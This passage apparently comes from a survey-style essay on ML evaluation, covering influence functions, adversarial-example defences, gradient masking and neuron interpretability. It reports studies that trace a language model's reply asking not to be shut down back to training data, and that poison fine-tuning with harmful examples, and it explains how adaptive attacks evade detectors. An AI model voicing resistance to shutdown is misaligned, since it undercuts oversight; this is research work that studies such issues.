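In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of statistical testing. But they retrained and computed influence for only the last layer. The loss is convex again when the other layers are frozen, so this is a much weaker test of whether depth matters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between their influence estimates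 and retraining results still fell sharply as networks grew.

Epifano and colleagues attribute the low scores to the evaluation. They show two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, one in which the estimates follow the measured changes closely and another in which they deviate widely. They also plotted the test loss during retraining, which settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST, as if the network had left its original minimum. Dataset size adds to the problem, because one example has a weight of about 0.0067 on Iris and 0.000017 on MNIST. More data makes the estimate more accurate for a mean, but it also makes the true effect too small to measure in a network that never quite settles. Epifano and colleagues reasonably conclude that the low scores do not prove the estimates wrong, but they do not show that the estimates are right.

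Bae, Ng and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum than continuing from the trained parameters. Damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters. Retraining also continues an unfinished training run, so some of the measured change is unrelated to the deleted example. The other two parts are errors from the linear approximation and from approximate matrix inversion. The first three parts were the largest in every task they tried.

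They argue that the formula approximates the answer to a different question. Let θˢ be the parameters at the end of training, finished or not, and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output on training input i. The new target is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D measures how far an output has moved from what the trained network gave, so the first term holds the predictions on the training data in place. The second rewards doing worse on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters near their old values. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In their MNIST experiments, the influence estimates had these Spearman correlations with each standard:

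| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These results complicate the claim that the formula works in small networks and gets worse in deeper ones. Even with two hidden layers, Bae and colleagues found no relation between the estimates and retraining from scratch. They deleted random examples, whereas the 0.86 and 0.87 came from deleting the most influential ones and retraining from the trained weights. They also found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts, and the straight-line error shrank as networks got wider, the opposite of what Basu and colleagues' explanation would suggest. The decline under one fixed procedure is well supported,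 since Epifano and colleagues also saw it on the larger datasets. But the close match in small networks owed a lot to favourable test conditions, so this case, too, is partly one of a weak check.

Adopting the new target defends influence functions by changing what they are claimed to estimate. That may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, which Bae and colleagues show is possible, but not for working out how a model would have behaved if its developers had never used a certain book.

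### Language models with billions of parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two matrices have a million each.

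Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences by their estimated influence on a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction passage about a ship's computer that seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Larger models appeared to draw on more abstract similarities. But the estimates fell to almost nothing when the key phrases in a training sequence appeared in reverse order, which surprised the researchers.

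Grosse and colleagues checked accuracy against the PBRF rather than retraining, and only on models of up to 810 million parameters. They say they did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. In the PBRF comparison, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA with much less computation, and better than comparing gradients without a Hessian. Retraining without one sequence might have shown little, because individual influences were usually small. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. The replies seem to depend on many sequences, each contributing a little.

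Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most pessimistic result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on harmless examples mixed with 20 harmful ones, then looked for the training examples that led to harmful replies. On Llama 2, a fast influence estimator called DataInf picked a harmful example as most influential 92.5% of the time when there were 20 harmless examples, but only 7.3% of the time when there were 230. RepSim, which compares the model's activations on two texts, stayed above 97%.

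The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, because Llama 2 gave harmful replies to about 90% of test requests after training on the mixture and to under 1% after training on harmless data alone. But the task suits RepSim, since harmful requests resemble one another whether or not they caused the model's harmful replies. One of Li and colleagues' explanations is weak. They conclude that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the influence formula also depends on the direction of the change, through the gradient on the test example.

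A controlled benchmark from October 2026 reverses part of their ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. RepSim did badly throughout, while BM25, a standard keyword search, did well. EK-FAC recovered a 0.70 share of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but only 0.45 when 50 did. For TRAK, another gradient method, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Some of this decline may come from asking about one document at a time, because if 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one of them should change almost nothing.

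Yu and colleagues also found a fault that has little to do with the Hessian. The usual loss for a token predicted with probability p is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without that factor, even if it is the token that states the fact. Replacing this loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), removes the factor. Combined with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, this change raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The new loss also improved results on an existing benchmark that did involve retraining.

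Other recent results are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. For *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether influence estimates for the model trained on the full corpus identified the removed text. The examples with the highest estimated influence were relevant on average but often did not contain the construction or fact.

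Sindlinger and colleagues also note growing doubts about using single-example deletion as a standard, since the result depends heavily on randomness in retraining and misses the combined effects of groups of examples. Averaging over many runs reduces the randomness but requires much more compute. For GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of deleting just 50 examples, because it repeated the whole procedure with 50 random seeds. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of parameters, although some researchers train small proxy models to predict data influence in larger ones.

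## Why did defences that held on MNIST fail on natural images?

Many defences against adversarial examples were broken soon after publication, although they should be easier to judge than influence estimates, because whether an altered image fools a network is clearer than the outcome of retraining. Some defences did protect networks that read MNIST digits, but they relied on peculiarities of the digits that photographs lack. Others had never protected anything, and a stronger attack on the original dataset would have shown it. Adversarial training survived serious testing on both kinds of image, though it protects photographs much less well.

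### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker creates an adversarial example by adding a small change to an image. A perturbation budget limits the size of the change so that a person still sees the same object. Most tests limit how much any single pixel's value may change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031.

Other budgets limit the number of pixels that change, or the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a length of 0.3, and changing all 784 by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4. Both changes fit within a per-pixel budget of 0.3, so a defence can be strong under one budget and weak under another.

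Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up. If a class score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, then changing one number by 0.031 changes the score by about 0.0003. Changing every number by 0.031, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 0.95. Deep networks can behave like weighted sums when the changes to the image are small. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list this among several proposed explanations and say that the geometric reasons remain mysterious.

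Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which no change within the allowed limit produces a wrong class. Researchers can't try every possible change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and measure the fraction of images the network still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the network on some of those images.

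### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

How much a test overstates a defence's robustness depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists and uses fixed attacks on the classifier alone. The second knows the detector completely and adapts the attack to find images that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to the trained version. A defence that fails only against adaptive attacks is still unsafe, since real attackers can adapt too.

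The same network can score differently depending on the attack used to test it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a defended MNIST network classified 95.6% of digits correctly under a quick attack that takes one step along the gradient, 93.2% under an attack with 40 smaller steps, and 89.3% under one with 100 steps and 20 starting points.

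The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, in a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained only on images altered by the one-step attack. It scored 95.1% against that attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% against an attack with several steps. The network had learned to recognise the particular alterations it saw in training.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express the problem as a difference between two losses:

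obscurity = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

A new defence can lower a network's average loss against one particular attack by making the network more robust, which also lowers its average loss when every image receives the worst change within the budget. But it can also do so by making damaging changes harder for that attack to find, leaving the worst-case loss high. A published score based on that attack looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a good score for a language model defence against a fixed list of known attacks does not show what an attacker who adapts to the defence could do.

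### How the digits made defences look good

MNIST makes it unusually easy to defend a classifier by rounding pixels. If every pixel is exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white) and an attacker may change each one by at most 0.3, black pixels stay between 0 and 0.3, and white pixels between 0.7 and 1. Rounding everything below 0.5 to 0 and everything else to 1 then restores the original image exactly, so the classifier needs no robustness of its own.

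MNIST images are mostly black and white, with a few grey pixels. More than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and about 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Only pixels in that middle range can cross the rounding threshold of 0.5 with an attack budget of 0.3, so the attacker can change only about 47 of the 784 pixels after rounding. Pixel values in a colour photograph are spread over the whole range. Rounding them would destroy most of the picture, and a pixel at 0.48 could still cross the threshold with a budget of 0.031.

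Several detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested relied on other peculiarities of the digits. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns and ranks the patterns by how much real images vary along them. Adversarial digits contained more of the lowest-ranked patterns than real digits did, and on MNIST the detector caught attacks by people who did not know about it.

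Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always black in real images, so the last 74 of the 784 patterns, which consist mainly of these pixels, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack slightly changes pixels across the whole image and leaves faint grey marks in the border, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was black. On CIFAR-10, where the edges of a picture vary as much as the rest, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

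A density detector compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer, rather than its pixels, with those of training images from the predicted class, and raised an alarm if few of them were close. On MNIST, it caught attackers who did not know it was in use. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density score than the originals, meaning that they looked more typical of their new, wrong class than the originals did of their own, so no alarm threshold could fix the problem. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type of method that earlier research had found effective for defending MNIST.

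A third approach retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. Its inventors made no claim about CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tested it there, it caught 70% of attacks but also wrongly flagged 40% of real images.

The MNIST results were weaker than they looked, although these comparisons fit the pattern of a method that works only in a small setting. Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker had to change a digit by an average Euclidean distance of 2.05 to fool an undefended network. An attacker who adapted to the retrained classifier succeeded every time with an average distance of 2.26, only 10% more. The density detector raised the average to 3.81, where people began to notice the changes. The detector therefore gave some protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, while the retrained classifier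 gave almost none on either.

Another MNIST defence looked effective because it was tested against a weak baseline. Keeping only the first 25 of each digit's 784 principal components made a fully connected network nearly three times as hard to fool, but such networks are easy to fool without the defence. Almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network was more robust, and applying the same reduction to one did not help.

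### A detector that did better on photographs

A defence can work better on richer data. One detector runs the network repeatedly on the same image with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, it caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. A single failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence, even when the attackers are experienced. On MNIST, the successful attack required an average distance of 3.68, close to the point where people notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the required distance rose about fivefold, proportionally more than on MNIST, but the changes remained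 invisible because the starting distance was so small. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

The dropout result shows that a good score on MNIST is not always inflated, and that a mediocre one can underestimate a method. The effect of the dataset depends on which of its properties a defence uses. MNIST's black borders help a detector that works on pixels, but have no obvious bearing on whether a network's outputs stay stable when some of its neurons are missing.

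### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Most of these defences added something to a network that its developers had trained in the usual way. Adversarial training changes the training itself. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training images, Mądry and colleagues looked for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

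Here y is the correct label, S is the set of all changes within the budget, and E is the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that hurts the current network most, and in the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two. It searches for a damaging change to each image, updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels, then searches again using the updated network.

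If the search solved the inner problem exactly, a low final loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those images. The search is only approximate, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that attacks following the gradient will not find a much higher loss, but it does not rule out a rare higher peak or a more successful attack of a different kind.

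An attack with about a tenth of the budget can be harder to defend against if the classes are closer together, as a classifier of one-pixel images shows. Suppose one class has the value 0, the other has the value 1, and the classifier separates them with a threshold. Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies the unaltered images correctly. If an attacker has a budget of 0.3, meaning they can change the pixel by up to that amount, they can move the classes to 0.3 and 0.7. Adversarial training then has to place the threshold between those values, but it can still get every image right. Now suppose the classes have the values 0.48 and 0.52 and the budget is only 0.031. The attacker can move the first to 0.511 and the second to 0.489, which reverses their order, so no threshold separates them. This doesn't prove that robust classifiers of photographs are impossible, because photographs have far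 more than one pixel and people classify the altered versions without difficulty.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of 89.3% under their strongest direct attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 45.8%, even though the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about a tenth as much. The gap in accuracy therefore understates the difference between the datasets. The two limits are not strictly comparable, though, because a change of 0.3 leaves a white stroke on a black background easy to read but would obscure much of the detail in a small photograph.

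The CIFAR-10 result was still a large improvement on a network without the defence, which scored 3.5% under the same attack. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under attack only slightly, from 43.7% to 45.8%. On MNIST, the smallest networks could not learn the task when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the multi-step attack, and they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks of the same type could learn it, so a sound defence can look useless when tested on a very small network.

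### What the MNIST network had learned

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust MNIST network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and computed

ReLU(αx − β),

which is zero until the pixel's value x exceeds β/α. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an example. A black pixel can reach 0.3 at most, so the output stays at zero whatever the attacker does to it. Adversarial training had discovered a version of the rounding trick without any instruction to look for one.

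The thresholds alone do not explain the result. When Mądry and colleagues built thresholding filters into a network by hand and trained it normally, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. One possible reason is that these filters block changes to dark pixels but let through changes to bright ones, whereas full rounding would remove both. The later layers must still handle the changes that get through.

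Schott and colleagues' earlier finding that this network was not much better than plain rounding depends on the measure. The two networks were equal in one respect, since an attack could fool either of them on half of the test digits by changing each pixel by 0.34 or less. But at the standard budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy and the rounding network had 64%. Schott and colleagues also ran attacks under the two other budgets, and the table gives the accuracy that remained after the most successful attack on each image. Their own method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), trains a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

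| MNIST network | Each pixel moves up to 0.3 | Euclidean length up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels change freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Rounded pixels | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network resisted attacks within the budget it was trained on and was somewhat more robust under the Euclidean budget, but it did worse than an undefended network when an attacker could change a few pixels completely. That last result makes sense for a network built on thresholds, because a large change to one pixel crosses any threshold. Schott and colleagues also generated images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as a "1" with over 90% confidence.

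The network was robust to small changes in every pixel, but much of its apparent robustness to other changes came from a weak evaluation. Mądry and colleagues had reported that fooling it took a median Euclidean distance above 5, whereas Schott and colleagues found 1.4 with an attack that does not use gradients. The median for the undefended network was 1.1. The thresholds probably left the gradient-based attacks with little gradient to follow.

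ABS was a more balanced defence on MNIST, but in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 it classified only 54% of test images correctly, even with no attack. Modelling everything a dog can look like is much harder than modelling everything a "3" can look like, which is feasible for a small generative model. Schott and colleagues thought better generative models might close the gap.

### Defences that failed on their own datasets

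Many defences failed without any change of dataset. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers who knew everything about the network. It kept to the datasets and attack budgets in the original claims, and where a defence covered MNIST and a larger dataset, it tested only on the larger one. Seven of the nine relied on a kind of gradient masking. Adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

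Gradient masking means that a defence deprives an attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding, for example, sends pixels at 0.48 and 0.481 both to 0, so the gradient (the slope) at that point is zero. A gradient-based attack then has no gradient to follow, even though raising the pixel by 0.03 would flip it to 1. The attack fails, and anyone who relies on it will overestimate the defence. On MNIST, rounding protects the pixels that cannot reach the threshold, but it also masks the gradients of those that can, so its real benefit is hard to measure with gradient-based attacks alone.

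Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others are random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the image through so many computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. In each case, the network remains vulnerable to an attacker who gets the missing information another way.

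Under the adapted attacks, the six defences that failed completely had between 0% and 9% accuracy, four of them on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The size and richness of the data played no part, because researchers had proposed these defences for the same datasets on which they failed. The exception was a defence for MNIST, which kept 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle gives no protection either, and that imperfections in the implementation prevented the best theoretical attack from working.

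Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using attacks that estimate the effect of a change by running the network instead of computing its gradient. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% accuracy under the original type of attack to below 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues found. An ImageNet defence that removed suspected alterations before classification fell from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training's 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 dropped very little in either study.

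The agreement between two teams with different attacks is strong evidence that the original tests were at fault. Athalye and colleagues also describe warning signs that need no larger network or new dataset:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient-based attack misses.
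- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so if a classifier still appears accurate under that budget, the attack must be poor. A mathematical guarantee, such as the one randomised smoothing provides, avoids this problem because it does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried.

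### Robustness on natural images since then

Adversarial training is still the basis of the best results on photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of four attacks on every network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 defended networks listed there with ordinary ones. In July 2026 the newest entries were from 2024, and the leading ones for the per-pixel budget had these scores:

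| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, with the same perturbation budget and stronger standard attacks. The defence therefore transferred to natural images, though less well than the MNIST results suggested. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into ten times as many classes. The best CIFAR-100 network keeps only about 60% of its ordinary accuracy under attack, compared with 80% for the best CIFAR-10 network, so image size can't explain all of the difficulty. The ImageNet figure looks better than the CIFAR-100 one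 partly because the attacks on ImageNet have half the perturbation budget.

All three records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a step to networks that have already gone through adversarial training. The step suppresses small variations in activations around their average. It raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%. Suppressing small variations could also weaken the gradients that an attack follows. A standard set of attacks makes results comparable, but it is fixed, so the added points need testing with attacks adapted to MeanSparse more than the rest of the score does.

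The protection also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a related design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all datasets used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the same one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same design.

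More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the size of the real training set, and reached 74% accuracy on adversarial images. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

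People also seem to level off near 90% on the same images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants the altered pictures that fooled their best network and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer matched their original label. One attack changed a horse enough that people disagreed about what it was. The budget of 8/255 is meant to keep the object recognisable, but it sometimes fails to in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The realistic gap between the best networks and people is therefore closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

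Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for what remains. They took the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every point in the space, so any picture, even one of a truck, is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. In a simplified model with random ellipsoids, raising the set's dimension to the maximum reduced its expected squared distance to a random image from about 500 to about 50.

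Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as this account predicts. The correlation doesn't show whether high dimension causes the weakness or whether the dimension just falls when training makes a network more robust. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where an undefended network's sets varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions. Their main experiments compare networks only on natural images, so they don't show whether robust MNIST networks have smaller sets or simply benefit from pixels that are nearly all black or white.

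## Why could single neurons not carry the explanation of a network?

Mądry and colleagues could read the first layer of their robust MNIST network because each of the three filters it used depended on a single pixel. Deeper neurons combine the outputs of many others, and their weights alone rarely show what they respond to. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and try to name what those inputs share. This worked well for some neurons, but many others respond to several unrelated things, and the strongest examples often show only one of them.

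### How researchers read a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the neuron's activation and inspect the top ten or twenty. Feature visualisation creates an input instead. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels by a small step η in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a(x):

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x.

On its own, this procedure tends to produce the same kind of meaningless pattern as an adversarial attack. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours shapes people can recognise.

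Early results suggested that single neurons could have clear meanings. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, cite work from 2015 and 2017 that looked at the inputs that activated neurons most strongly and found neurons that responded to particular objects in photographs. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

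Some of the most careful work concerns curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, including top examples and feature visualisation. When they rotated an image that activated one detector, it gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one. They accept that a curve detector may have other triggers, but only rare or weak ones.

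### Neurons with several meanings

The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, feature visualisation produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which had nothing in common. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* proposes that such neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

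Other image networks have similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two from ResNet-50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider these separately.

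The images that activate a neuron most strongly can completely hide its responses to other things. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 for a cat's face and about 6 for the front of a car. ImageNet has thousands of cat photographs, so the top 20 images will all be cats and the neuron will look like a cat detector. But the neuron still passes an activation of about 6 to the next layer whenever the front of a car appears.

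Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model trained so that very few neurons fired at once. The neuron fired strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy" and weakly on personal pronouns. The model used both levels, predicting "acy" after a strong activation and words such as "was" or "had" after a weak one. A list of the neuron's top examples would have contained only "diplomacy".

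### How the meaning of a BERT neuron changed with the dataset

The choice of dataset can mislead in a similar way. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four sources (Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels) through BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron.

On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

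Two people also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Some of the top examples came from random directions instead of neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Furthest along a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
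| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Neurons therefore did no better than the randomised baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has no meaning. In another region, the sentences furthest along the same direction share a different topic.

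Some directions had a more general meaning. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 23% to 30% of the word and neuron pairs tested. For about 6% of pairs, the frequency rose steadily in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections, or fell steadily in both. If the two datasets were unrelated, we would expect this for about 3% of pairs.

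The finding that neurons did no better than random directions may not apply to other parts of a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that rotating the vectors passed between a transformer's layers, along with the weights that read and write them, would not change the model's output. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested single positions in those vectors, and the rotation argument gives little reason to expect features to line up with them. There is some reason to expect features to line up with the neurons inside a layer, because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. The warning about relying on one dataset applies both to these neurons and to the positions Bolukbasi and colleagues tested.

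Some neurons may be less prone to this error. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token should behave consistently in any context. It drew its top examples from a deliberately mixed collection of text, and each set of examples came from at least two parts of the collection.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Reading neurons by hand is also slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

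1. GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. Just over half a percent scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, they covered most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Most of the neurons with these high-scoring explanations were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university seminar.

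Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They wrote an explanation for a random direction, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. This suggests that neurons are a poor choice of unit, although some of the gain may come from optimizing each direction for the same score used to judge it.

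Even the high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, 36% of the phrases that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated it fell outside the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday".

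Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the test will almost never expose the mistake.

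They also tested how well several neurons together could predict whether a phrase matched an explanation. For each explanation, they picked either neurons with similar explanations or random neurons from the same layer, and fitted a weighted sum of their activations. They scored the predictions with F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 when every prediction is correct.

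| Number of neurons | Neurons with similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
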